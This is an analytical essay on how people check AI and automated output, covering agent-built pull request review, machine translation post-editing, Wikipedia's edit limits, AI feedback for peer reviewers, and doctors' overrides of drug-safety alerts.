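GitHub records who approved a pull request and when, but not what they read. For *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) asked the reviewers what they had read. Manji is the technical lead at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. Coding agents prepare most of the changes there, and two other engineers both write code and review pull requests.

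Over about three weeks in September and October 2026, the two engineers' accounts recorded 259 approvals. The median was 6.5 per reviewer-day (a day on which one engineer approved at least one pull request), which would allow about 74 minutes for each if the engineer did nothing else in an eight-hour day. The mean was 9.25, so some days must have been much busier. These figures don't measure how long the engineers spent on each pull request, and some approvals only renewed an earlier one after a routine update.

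Manji asked both engineers to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they read and understand every changed line in agent-built pull requests. The first answered 3 and the second 4. The first engineer reads a good part of the changes but leaves the line-by-line reading to AI agents, which also run the tests and draft the review. Agents and automated checks confirm that the author has applied earlier suggestions and that the code hasn't changed since the last approval. The first engineer checks whether the agents' findings are valid, settles the final wording, and decides whether to block the change and what needs follow-up. The second engineer checks the tests that the agent wrote and looks for needless complexity.

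The first engineer's method can remove false alarms from the AI review, but it is less suited to finding what the AI missed. Someone who starts from a list of findings has no prompt to look elsewhere, which makes the method vulnerable to the omission errors of automation bias. The engineer has some protection because they also check the claims against real data.

Both engineers said review had mattered when they compared the change with something outside the code. The first ran a new test five times on their own machine and saw it fail three times, although it had passed the automated checks. The author fixed it before the merge. The second gave the example of trying boundary values, the extreme inputs at which programs often fail. Reviews added little when they only confirmed what the automated checks had shown, or when the second engineer read the changes in isolation, "like a model would".

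A useful finding doesn't always change what gets merged. The first engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that a misleading figure be corrected. GitHub has no separate category for conditional approval, and both merged without the correction. The engineer later proposed the fix separately for one of them. A count of approvals wouldn't distinguish these two from unconditional ones.

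Two people at one company can't show what is typical. They admitted to their manager that they don't read every line, which is fairly credible because being questioned by a manager would, if anything, encourage them to exaggerate how carefully they read. Reviewers requested changes on 5.2% of the pull requests that merged in this period, which could reflect good code or light review.

### What AI reviewers add

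AI reviewers read the changed code and post comments. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of the 281 agent pull requests that had only automated reviewers and 68.4% of the 1,176 that had only human reviewers. Projects closed 34.9% and 21.6%, respectively, without merging, and the rest were still open.

The merge rates don't establish Chowdhury and colleagues' conclusion that AI reviewers should support human ones and not replace them, though it may be good advice. People choose which pull requests to review. Nachuma and Zibran found that receiving a review was the strongest predictor of merging, and suggest that reviewers spend their time on changes that already look promising. If so, the pull requests left to AI reviewers would merge less often even if the AI's comments were excellent. A lower merge rate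 would also be good if the AI reviewers were exposing bad code.

Chowdhury and colleagues also rated the comments on the 98 pull requests in the AI-only group that projects had closed. They counted a comment as useful if it contained words related to topics such as crashes, security or performance. In 60% of these pull requests, fewer than about a third of the comments were useful by this standard. They take this as evidence that poor comments contribute to abandonment. But they didn't rate the comments on merged pull requests, and those may have been no more useful. A keyword count can also miss a real bug that the reviewer describes in other words.

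One analysis found that developers acted on 60% of human reviewers' comments but on only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from AI reviewers, depending on the tool. Some of the AI comments they did not act on may have been correct, just as doctors who override most alerts may override some that matter.

Maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests after they started using GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, with about 14% more comments on each. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) tested whether the AI reviewer reduced maintainers' work in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* They compared 689 maintainers who adopted the tool, which became widely available in February 2025, with maintainers who had not yet adopted it.

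One reason seems to be that faster feedback attracted more contributions. Pull requests from people jumped in the first month, then fell, eventually below the comparison group's level, while those from automated accounts kept rising. But maintainers chose when to start using the tool, and some may have started because they expected more work.

Pull requests from people merged slightly faster when Copilot reviewed them. At any given moment, an open pull request from a person was about 4% more likely to merge if it had a Copilot review. Part of this gain may have come from people submitting smaller changes, which are easier to review, after Copilot review was adopted. Pull requests from automated accounts were about 21% less likely to merge at any given moment if Copilot had reviewed them. That result is weak evidence about coding agents, because most of the automated accounts followed fixed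 rules, such as updating outside components, and agents opened only 1.7% of the pull requests in the study.

### Whether review is the bottleneck

Agents can produce code much faster than people can read it, so many developers expect review to limit how much software a team can deliver. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, provides the most extensive evidence. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Agents running locally alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%. Releases, the finished versions a project publishes, rose by only 20%.

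Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How far extra code can make up for limited human effort depends on the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. A low value like this means that the two are poor substitutes. For a single stage in which code and human effort have equal weight (a simplification for illustration), the formula is

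Y = (½·X⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is output, X is the amount of code and H is human effort, all equal to 1 before the developer adopts AI. The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, as 1 − 1/0.25. If human effort stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Raising the code by 741%, to 8.41 times the original amount, increases output by 26%, and an unlimited supply of code would do no better than that. More human effort, or better tools for the later stages, would be the only way past this ceiling.

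The model fits the pattern, but the researchers inferred the human bottleneck from the shrinking gains and did not observe people falling behind on reviews. Their figures also suggest that much of the loss happens before developers open a pull request. Lines of code rose to 8.41 times the original level and pull requests to 1.65 times, so lines per pull request rose roughly fivefold. Pull requests per release rose by only about 38%. Other people review the code after the pull request is opened, so a review queue can't directly explain the larger drop between lines of code and pull requests.

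A shortage of review time could have an indirect effect, if developers hold back changes because they know nobody has time to read them. But agents may also write more lines than a task needs, or developers may use them for experiments they never intended to submit. If each pull request contains five times as much code, reviewers working at their old speed will need five times as long to read all of it.

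Faster review would not remove every limit, because it would not bring new apps more users. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of them.

Agents' pull requests often merge quickly, which is evidence against a general backlog. Nachuma and Zibran found that half of the resolved Codex pull requests were resolved in under an hour. But teams can also avoid a backlog by reviewing less, and a merge within minutes may mean that they did. At Bashi AI, the median time from opening to merging a pull request rose from 1 hour to 21.7 hours after the company began to enforce approval by someone other than the author, even though weekly merges nearly tripled over the same period. Manji cautions that the company changed its testing and merging procedures at the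 same time, and that the 21.7 hours include time spent finishing the code as well as waiting for a reviewer.

Agarwal and colleagues found the same disagreement among practitioners in a sample of 3,100 blog articles and online discussions about code review. Some described review as the new bottleneck, while others thought AI could take over most of it. The researchers propose that AI's effect on review depends on the team, especially its members' expertise and how it organises review. They based this theory on what developers wrote, and it still needs testing against what happens in their projects.

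## What editors and translators keep and change in AI text

Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but editors usually have to compare a sentence with its source. Translators have checked machine output this way for decades. The European Commission's translation service had a working machine translation system in the 1980s, and its translators now often start from a machine's version of a sentence and correct it, a practice called post-editing.

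The usual measure of post-editing is edit distance, the smallest number of changes needed to turn the machine's version into the translator's. A common form counts every word inserted, deleted or replaced, and every phrase moved, then divides the total by the number of words in the final version. If the machine writes "The committee approved the report yesterday" and the translator changes "approved" to "rejected", that is one edit in six words, or about 17%.

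Edit distance compares only the AI's text with the final version, so a sentence that a translator checks for five minutes and leaves unchanged scores zero, the same as one the translator never reads.

### Edits in everyday translation work

In late 2018, 20 experienced translators at the Commission did their normal work for a month with machine suggestions switched on for half of each document. Their edit distance averaged 29% into French and 41% into Finnish. They left only 8% of the suggested segments unchanged in French and 6% in Finnish, and these were mostly short. (A segment is usually a sentence or a short phrase.)

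The translators seem to have checked these unchanged segments before accepting them. They spent about 3.2 seconds per word on them in French and 2.1 in Finnish, where translating from scratch took about three times as long. However, the timings exclude segments that took less than half a second per word, on the assumption that the translator had saved them by accident. They therefore probably also exclude any sentence that a translator approved without reading.

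The amount of editing correlated only weakly with the time it took (0.33 for French and 0.40 for Finnish), so edit distance is a poor guide to how much work a translator put into a sentence.

*LangMark* (2025) is a larger record of ordinary work, with 206,983 segments from the marketing documents of Smartsheet, a software company. A translation system tailored to the company produced the first versions. Linguists with more than five years' experience then corrected them, under instructions to keep as much of the machine's wording as possible.

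| Translation from English into | Edits per 100 words | Character overlap with the final version (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 14.6 | 89.7 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 14.6 | 89.1 |
| Spanish | 19.4 | 86.0 |
| French | 27.0 | 81.5 |
| German | 31.4 | 81.1 |
| Russian | 45.5 | 68.5 |
| Japanese | 74.7 | 69.8 |

The Japanese figure is probably misleading. Japanese has no spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces can treat a whole phrase as one word and count a small correction as replacing all of it. When changes are measured by characters, the Japanese translations needed about as much change as the Russian ones.

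Many of the linguists' edits fixed punctuation and capitalization or replaced an acceptable word with the client's preferred term. Others corrected the meaning, as when the system had translated the business term "pitch" into German as the word for tar.

Edit distance also depends on which version the translator started from. *LangMark* compares the linguists' final versions with the output of four commercial systems. In Italian, that output would have needed 25 to 33 edits per 100 words, compared with 14.6 for the tailored system the linguists started from. The tailored system may well be better, but part of the gap arises because the linguists kept its wording wherever they could. An equally good sentence from another system would count as needing edits because its wording differed from the final version.

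### Errors that remain after editing

*LangMark* treats the linguists' versions as correct, so it can't show which errors they missed. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this by planting 13 serious errors, such as a missing "not" or two swapped numbers, in machine translations of biomedical abstracts and social media posts. Half of the 24 professional translators edited Italian translations and half edited Dutch ones.

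Six of the translators saw plain text. The others saw text in which one of three methods had highlighted words that might be wrong. One method highlighted the words the translation model was least certain about, and it happened to mark all 13 seeded errors in both languages.

| Seeded error | Corrected without highlights | Corrected with every error highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Added text | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
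| Title translated literally | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Wrong number | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Verb meaning reversed | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Negation removed | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Two numbers swapped | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Wrong acronym (four errors) | 1 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| All 13 errors | 34 of 78 (44%) | 47 of 78 (60%) |

Without highlights, the translators caught fewer than half of the errors. They did worst on acronyms, perhaps because acronyms often change in translation and an unfamiliar one can look deliberate. The translators worked without their usual spellcheckers and glossaries, so they might do better in their normal jobs.

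Translators failed to correct 40% of the seeded errors even when the software had highlighted all of them. The highlights covered 16 to 20% of the text, and most of the highlighted text did not need changing. Some translators said they had started ignoring the highlights because other errors were not highlighted. This resembles alert fatigue, although the translators had to read the whole text anyway.

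Other translators also assessed a random sample of 148 segments for ordinary errors before and after editing. They called an error major if it seriously affected how well a reader could understand or rely on the text. The figures below are for translators who worked without highlights:

| | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text changed | 5% | 14% |
| Major errors before editing | 55 | 39 |
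| Major errors after editing | 19 | 24 |
| Minor errors before editing | 95 | 95 |
| Minor errors after editing | 79 | 77 |

The Dutch translators changed nearly three times as much text as the Italian translators but removed a smaller share of the major errors, 38% compared with 65%. The amount of editing can therefore be a bad guide to how many serious errors a translator removed. The result doesn't show that Italian translators are better, because each group had only three translators and different people assessed the two languages. Of the 43 major errors left in the two languages, 28 were mistranslations, which are harder to notice than clumsy phrasing because the sentence may read well.

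Italian translators who saw the uncertainty highlights changed 13% of the text, yet their versions had 42 major errors, more than twice as many as their colleagues' versions without highlights. The Dutch versions had fewer major errors with highlights (18) than without (24). Each group had three people, so these could easily be differences between individuals. It's also possible that highlights help translators find marked errors while drawing attention away from unmarked ones.

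The quality of the machine translation may affect the final version too. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators post-edited specialised texts from several systems, and those who started from worse output tended to produce worse translations. This would happen if translators caught a roughly constant share of the errors, since more errors at the start would leave more at the end. Experts in language technology did better on average, and starting from the weakest system's output didn't seem to make their translations worse.

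### Wikipedia's minimum amount of editing

Wikipedia has used the amount of editing to decide whether people may publish machine-translated articles. Its Content Translation tool shows volunteers an article beside a machine translation and calculates how much of the translation they have changed. *CX2*, a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, where the tool's developers track their work, describes a planned warning for any paragraph with more than 50% of its text unchanged. Another page there describes a plan to block publication if more than 99% of the whole article was unchanged. Each language's Wikipedia could adjust these defaults.

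Suppose a 1,000-word translation has five wrong words and the tool counts changes word by word. An editor who corrects only those five leaves 99.5% of the text unchanged, so the tool blocks the article until they change five more words. Under a stricter 70% limit, which developers discussed for the Indonesian Wikipedia, the editor would have to change 295 more words instead of five. An editor who rewrites 300 correct words and misses all five errors could publish under either limit.

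The developers knew that good translations could exceed the limits. One proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator would have allowed up to 95% unmodified machine text in a paragraph if the editor had seen the warning and marked it as resolved. Another would have tightened the limit for people whose earlier translations had been deleted, but a participant in that discussion objected that a single deletion could lower someone's limit from 99% to 66%.

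Wikimedia uses deletion rates to adjust the limits. Wikipedians delete about 3% of articles created with Content Translation and about 12% of other new articles (Velaga, 2024, *Variables Affecting Deletion Rate of Articles*). The lower rate is weak evidence that editors check the translations well, because a translated article already exists on another Wikipedia, so its subject has usually passed one community's test of whether it deserves an article. Many of the deleted articles that weren't translations probably failed that test.

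Velaga also compared about 545,000 translations from the two years to the end of 2023. Excluding first-time editors, people had modified an average of 34% of the text in articles that were later deleted and 25% in those that survived. The pattern remained after Velaga adjusted for the editor's experience, article length and other factors. An increase in the human-modified share from 10% to 20% was associated with a 7% higher probability of deletion, so a 5% risk would become about 5.4%.

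Editing probably didn't cause the deletions. People may edit more when the machine translation is bad, and some problems may remain after editing. Everything in the data had passed whatever limits were in force, so the comparison can't show what would happen without those limits. Still, if more editing usually meant better checking, we would expect some benefit.

Deletion is also a weak measure of errors. Wikipedians deleted 7.4% of translations on the 11th to 20th largest Wikipedias but 1.6% on those outside the top 50, where Velaga suspects that fewer people patrol new articles. And an article with one wrong date will probably survive, whether or not somebody later fixes the date.

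Requiring edits is therefore a poor substitute for checking. It may usefully slow the bulk publishing of raw machine text, but a synonym swap satisfies the requirement as well as a correction does. Velaga suggests also looking at features such as references, links and length. Almost none of the 112,000 translations that met at least five of six such criteria were deleted. These criteria would help identify finished articles, but a mistranslated article can also meet them.

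### AI suggestions for peer reviewers

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with people who reviewed papers for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference. About an hour after someone submitted a review, an AI system posted suggestions for improving it, which the reviewer could ignore. The system could suggest making a vague criticism more specific, point to a passage the reviewer seemed to have missed, or flag an unprofessional remark.

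The researchers randomly selected 22,467 reviews, and 18,946 of them received suggestions. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. These figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the system skipped reviews it classified as already good. But even if nobody had revised the skipped reviews, the rate for all the selected reviews would be 22%, so the suggestions clearly led many people to revise.

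Reviewers adopted 12,222 of the 69,836 suggestions, or about 18%. Adoption depended mostly on whether they revised the review at all. Reviewers who revised adopted two-thirds of their suggestions, and about 89% of the unadopted suggestions were on reviews that nobody revised. Some of those reviewers may have considered the suggestions and disagreed, while others may never have opened them. Adoption rates varied little by type of suggestion, from 14% to 18%.

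The researchers used Claude Sonnet 3.5, the language model that also generated the suggestions, to classify whether reviewers had adopted them. The model compared the original review, the suggestion and the revised review, and was instructed to answer no if the reviewer's comment still appeared word for word. The researchers tested it on 222 suggestions that they had labelled by hand, and it disagreed with their labels in 15 cases. In 13 of these, the model classified a suggestion as adopted when the researchers had labelled it as not adopted, an error rate of 14% among the 90 suggestions with that label.

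The researchers looked again at those 13 disagreements and concluded that the model was right in eight and that the other five were open to interpretation. This suggests the count is reasonably accurate. However, this check can't reveal mistakes that the person and the model both made, so the true accuracy could be somewhat lower.

Adopting a suggestion could take a lot of thought or very little. One reviewer complained that a method was tested only on image classification. The AI offered two sample questions about extending it to other tasks, and the reviewer added them word for word. Another reviewer asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. The AI pointed out that the paper seemed to report this already, and the reviewer asked about a newer version of Llama instead. The second reviewer presumably went back to the paper, or at least thought about what they wanted to know.

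Two researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the AI suggestions they received. Thakkar and colleagues also cite evidence that length biases people's judgments of reviews, and the revised reviews were on average 80 words longer. The revisions may well have been improvements, but 89% is probably too high for revised reviews in general.

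The trial didn't measure how many suggestions were wrong or unhelpful, so it can't show whether reviewers were good at rejecting those. The system had to quote the paper when it claimed a reviewer had misunderstood something, so it made few such claims. Most suggestions were requests for more detail, and accepting an unnecessary one wastes some of the authors' time but seldom introduces a false statement.

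### Suggested replies in customer support

Customer support agents have less time to consider a suggestion because a customer is waiting. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) summarises Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of an AI assistant for 5,179 agents. The assistant raised productivity and improved customers' sentiment, and fewer agents left their jobs. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, while the most skilled and experienced gained little.

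Following suggestions often can mean different things for new and expert agents. A new agent may learn the solution from the AI, whereas an expert, like an experienced programmer using autocomplete, may see only what they were about to type. Agents who follow more suggestions may also get better results partly because the AI does best on easy problems, which they would have handled well anyway.

In a survey published in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), about 77% of the agents surveyed at the Chinese company Alibaba agreed that an AI assistant's suggestions made them faster, but fewer (64%) agreed that the suggestions were good. Only 7% disagreed, and most of the rest were neutral. Some agents may find a mediocre suggestion useful because they can fix it faster than they can write a reply. This would be sensible if they notice the errors, but ratings of speed don't show whether they do.

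### Style edits and factual corrections

Edit distance gives no extra weight to the changes that matter most. Changing "approved" to "rejected" in the committee example reverses the meaning and scores 17%. Rewriting the original sentence as "Yesterday the committee gave the report its approval" keeps the meaning but scores 50%, because it takes four edits and the new sentence has eight words.

A high rejection rate is weak evidence of how many factual errors reviewers caught, even if it counts changed sentences instead of words. The Commission's translators changed more than 90% of the machine's segments, but when a segment contained an error, they may have changed only its style. They also weren't necessarily wrong to change factually correct segments, because a legal text needs the correct terms and tone too.

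In *QE4PE*, translators working without highlights changed 9% of the social media text and 2% of the biomedical text in Italian, and 19% and 10% in Dutch. Style errors were more common in the social media posts, and accuracy errors in the biomedical abstracts. An employer who looked only at the amount of editing could wrongly conclude that the abstracts needed less attention, although a mistake there could be more serious.

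Telling style edits from error corrections requires someone to compare each change with the source and label what it fixed. The same is true of AI-written medical notes, where a doctor might rewrite a paragraph for style or correct a single dose.

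## Which drug-safety alerts doctors override, and how often they are right

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software checks the order and the patient's record against a database of rules, and shows an alert if a rule matches. The rules cover unsuitable doses, allergies, duplicate drugs, and drugs that are risky for the patient's condition or in combination. Some alerts block the order until the doctor responds, and others are lines of text that the doctor can ignore. A doctor overrides an alert by going ahead with the order anyway.

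*Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention* (Shao, Choudhary and Majumdar, 2026) gives the example of a patient who takes two branded drugs, Dytor Plus, which contains spironolactone, and Telsar, which contains telmisartan. A rule lists that pair of ingredients as potentially harmful. A patient on n drugs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check, which is 10 pairs for 5 drugs and 45 for 10, and few doctors could remember them all.

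Most drug-safety alert systems follow fixed rules that take little account of the individual patient, according to *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024). In intensive care at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, for example, doctors who replaced one blood thinner with another got a warning about combining the two, because the software still counted the old drug as active. Doctors are right to override a mistaken alert like this.

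Drug-safety alerts are much older than coding agents, and the evidence about them is better in one respect. Experts have reviewed patients' charts to judge whether doctors were right to override individual alerts.

### What the experts found

At a 793-bed teaching hospital, staff overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts over three years. Reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate. The share was 98% for duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% for allergy alerts, but 26.4% for alerts based on the patient's age and 2.2% for renal alerts, which concern drugs that are risky for people with poor kidney function.

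If doctors override 73.3% of alerts and 40% of those overrides are wrong, they wrongly dismiss about 29% of all alerts (0.733 × 0.40). This estimate is only approximate because the 40% figure includes some alert types that the 73.3% excludes, such as renal and age-based alerts, and depends heavily on how many overrides of each type the reviewers judged.

The calculation also doesn't cover the 27% of alerts that doctors accepted. If all of these deserved acceptance, 56 of every 100 alerts were right and doctors overrode 29 of them, a false rejection rate of 52%. If none did, doctors overrode every right alert. The catch rate, here the share of wrong alerts that doctors overrode, could be anywhere from 62% to 100%. So doctors overrode at least about half of the right alerts, and the figures can't establish that they overrode wrong alerts more often than right ones.

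Other studies allow the same calculation. An earlier outpatient study covered 157,483 alerts. Prescribers overrode 52.6% of them, and reviewers judged 53% of a sample of 600 overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers drug-interaction alerts in primary care, and *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers kidney-related alerts.

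| Alerts | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Share of all alerts wrongly overridden | Lowest possible false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital inpatients | 73.3% | 60% | 29% | 52% |
| Outpatients | 52.6% | 53% | 25% | 34% |
| Primary care, interactions only | 60% | 68.2% | 19% | 32% |
| Outpatients, renal only | 78.2% | 29.4% | 55% | 72% |
| Intensive care | 88.5% | 81.6% | 16% | 59% |

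The figures in the last two columns are rough because the reviewed overrides were not always typical. The primary care reviewers, for instance, sampled only the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. Still, the intensive care doctors had the highest override rate but wrongly dismissed the smallest share of alerts, so ranking hospitals by override rate could make the safer ones look less safe.

### A study that judged the accepted alerts too

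Park and colleagues reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul, including alerts that doctors had followed. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged whether each alert was relevant to the patient and whether the doctor had responded appropriately.

| | Doctor overrode it | Doctor followed it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alerts (28) | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alerts (354) | 340 | 8 | 6 |

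The doctors correctly overrode at least 96% of the irrelevant alerts, but they also wrongly overrode 54% of the relevant ones, which is not a good result.

The panel judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate. Only 28 of the 382 alerts were relevant, so a doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have scored 92.7%. When nearly all alerts are irrelevant, the overall share of appropriate responses is a very poor measure of doctors' judgement.

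There are also reasons to doubt the 54% and 96%. Park and colleagues counted an alert as relevant only if it suited the patient's condition and had actually helped the doctor. An alert that the doctor followed would meet that standard more easily, which would make doctors look more discerning than they were. The panel members often disagreed before they discussed the cases. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.47 on relevance and 0.28 on the doctors' responses. The sample left out interaction alerts and came from 20 medications whose alerts doctors often overrode.

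The study also found that the hospital's log undercounted overrides. The log had recorded 182 of the alerts as not overridden, but in at least 155 of these cases the doctor withdrew the order and then placed the same one again within 48 hours. Some of these doctors may have withdrawn the order to check something, which would make the eventual override more considered than an immediate one. An earlier study of the same hospital, based on logs alone, found an override rate of 61.9%, compared with 92.9% in the chart review. Part of the gap comes from the choice of medications and a change of rule database.

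### Why doctors override so many alerts

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of drug-drug interaction alerts. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so a typical override rate can accompany very good or very poor judgement.

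The number of alerts is one likely cause of overrides. In the study of renal alerts, prescribers who triggered more than 20 overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among the others. Alert fatigue could explain this, but prescribers who see many renal alerts may also treat more patients with kidney disease and know the drugs better. The most frequent overriders were right slightly less often, which slightly supports the fatigue explanation.

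*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of interruptive alert at the Mayo Clinic, excluding allergy and interaction alerts. Eleven kinds accounted for nearly half of all overrides. One of them, which warned that nobody had verified the medications a patient took before admission, appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff took no action 299,523 times.

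Unlike the other two causes, low relevance makes overriding the correct response. Many intensive care patients at Brigham had a recorded allergy to a combined painkiller such as oxycodone with acetaminophen (paracetamol), and the software warned against acetaminophen alone. Of 99 overrides of acetaminophen allergy alerts, only 10 involved a recorded allergy to acetaminophen by itself. Renal alerts there had become mostly warnings about supplements such as potassium and magnesium, and doctors overrode 97.1% of them, usually appropriately. The hospital's older software had used tailored renal alerts, and overrides of those were wrong much more often. New software can therefore change how often overrides are right, even if the doctors don't change.

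Doctors also seem to consider the patient's history when deciding whether to override an alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 96% of the alerts when the patient had no record of taking these drugs, but only 40% when the patient had taken them before. It is sensible to consider past use, but it doesn't prove that the next prescription is safe.

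The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts can be uninformative or wrong. In intensive care, the most common reason for overriding drug-interaction alerts was "Will monitor", which would be true of nearly any patient there. In a separate study, reviewers checked overrides where clinicians had called the alert inaccurate. The clinicians were right in 40 of 48 allergy cases but in none of the 15 interaction cases.

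### How to tell fatigue from judgement

Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for high override rates, but researchers seldom define it precisely enough to test. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a working definition. That review measured fatigue by the number of alerts, which confuses a possible cause with its effect. Only three of the 22 reported how many overrides were appropriate.

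Ray and colleagues suggest comparing override rates across types of alert to tell whether doctors read them. Tired doctors who dismiss everything would override all types at similar rates. In intensive care at Brigham, doctors overrode 97.1% of renal alerts but 2.3% of alerts about drugs that older patients should not take, so they were not dismissing everything.

The outpatient figures look worse. Prescribers overrode 78.0% of renal alerts and 77.4% of allergy alerts, yet only 12% of the renal overrides were appropriate, compared with 92% of the allergy overrides. Dismissing alerts out of habit would produce roughly this pattern, but habit can't fully explain it, because the overall override rate of 52.6% means that prescribers overrode some other types of alert much less often. They may also have underestimated the danger to the kidneys, in which case making alerts clearer would help more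 than reducing their number.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue directly, as a sustained fall in the share of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. For example, if doctors responded appropriately to 85% of alerts in the first months and 70% a year later, with similar alerts and workloads, the drop would count as fatigue.

This measure is much better than an override rate because it does not penalise doctors for overriding useless alerts. But it needs experts to judge followed and overridden alerts repeatedly, and the Seoul panel shows that consistent judgements can be hard to get. It would also miss doctors who were already tired of alerts when the baseline began. And where 93% of alerts are irrelevant, doctors could stop reading them and their share of appropriate responses would barely change. Measuring responses to relevant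 alerts separately would avoid that problem.

### Whether wrong overrides harm patients

O'Sullivan and colleagues found that only five of 44 studies measured clinical outcomes. Some of the best evidence comes from the Brigham intensive care units, where two pharmacists judged whether 2,448 overrides from 2016 and 2017 were appropriate. Other reviewers, who didn't know the pharmacists' judgments, then looked for injuries the drugs might have caused. They found 16.5 possible or definite injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

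The sixfold difference suggests that the pharmacists correctly identified the more dangerous overrides, but it doesn't show that following the alerts would have prevented all the extra injuries. In 52 of the 56 overrides linked to an injury, the drug was only possibly connected to it. The most common serious event was a lengthening of the QTc interval, a change on a heart trace that can signal a risk of dangerous rhythms. The pharmacists considered the patient's initial QTc when they judged overrides, so patients already close to the danger level were probably more likely both to have an override judged inappropriate and to cross that level.

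### Orders that come already ticked

Some alerts include an order for the recommended treatment, already ticked. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) analyses data from a trial of such an alert in 15 primary care clinics. The alert appeared when a doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure. The doctor could accept the ticked orders for a drug and a blood test, put the alert off until the next visit, or override it with a reason.

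Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts and put off 14.6%. Clicking "accept" only moved the orders to a list, where the doctor still had to sign them. Doctors signed 33% to 39% of the accepted orders to start the two main kinds of blood pressure drug, and 12% to 14% of the accepted orders to change a dose. They accepted the blood test after 28.2% of alerts, but only about 9% of alerts led to a signed test this way, so counting acceptances would have overstated the number of tests about threefold.

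In the University of Pennsylvania study, by contrast, clinicians ordered most of the pre-ticked hepatitis C tests, which were part of a set of orders they were already completing. The blood pressure orders appeared before the doctor had seen the patient and needed a separate signature later. A pre-ticked box seems to have the most influence when the doctor's next routine click places the order, which is also when an unsuitable order is easiest to miss.

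There was some of that risk here too. Four drug orders seem to have been signed by mistake, and were discovered because patients contacted their doctors. One patient had noticed losartan, a blood pressure drug they had never taken, on their medication list.

The alert may have helped more than its log shows. Patients received a recommended treatment or test in 49.9% of cases when their doctor saw the alert, compared with 34.6% when the doctor didn't. Many doctors apparently dismissed the alert and then placed a similar order themselves.

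### Filtering alerts with machine learning

Hospitals can reduce irrelevant alerts by switching off rules that experts consider unhelpful. Graafsma and colleagues cite a study in which intensive care units kept only the interaction alerts relevant to intensive care, and the number of high-risk drug combinations fell by 12%. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) recommends limiting interaction alerts to severe risks and dropping duplicate alerts for drugs such as laxatives.

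Machine learning could make finer distinctions by hiding an alert for one patient and showing it for another. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) describes a model trained on two years of the center's alerts to predict which ones staff would dismiss. The researchers then used how the model made its predictions to suggest better alert rules.

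Hiding the alerts that doctors are likely to dismiss would be dangerous. A filter trained only on the outpatient overrides would treat renal and allergy alerts as equally useless, because prescribers overrode both about 78% of the time. Yet at least 69 of every 100 renal alerts deserved attention, counting only the alerts that doctors were wrong to override, compared with at least 6 of every 100 allergy alerts. The override rate would fall, but the filter would keep hiding warnings that doctors should have heeded. Using the model to propose new rules is safer, provided that experts check whether the dismissals were justified.

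Some systems learn from prescriptions instead, and flag orders that look unusual for the patient. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that one such system, MedAware, produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the older rules at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. Its alerts were 5 times as clinically relevant and caused over 8 times as many prescribing changes. If those last two figures are rates per alert, as seems likely, doctors made only about a twelfth as many changes in total. The comparison doesn't show whether the missing changes were important. In a study at two Boston centres, the existing software would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's alerts.

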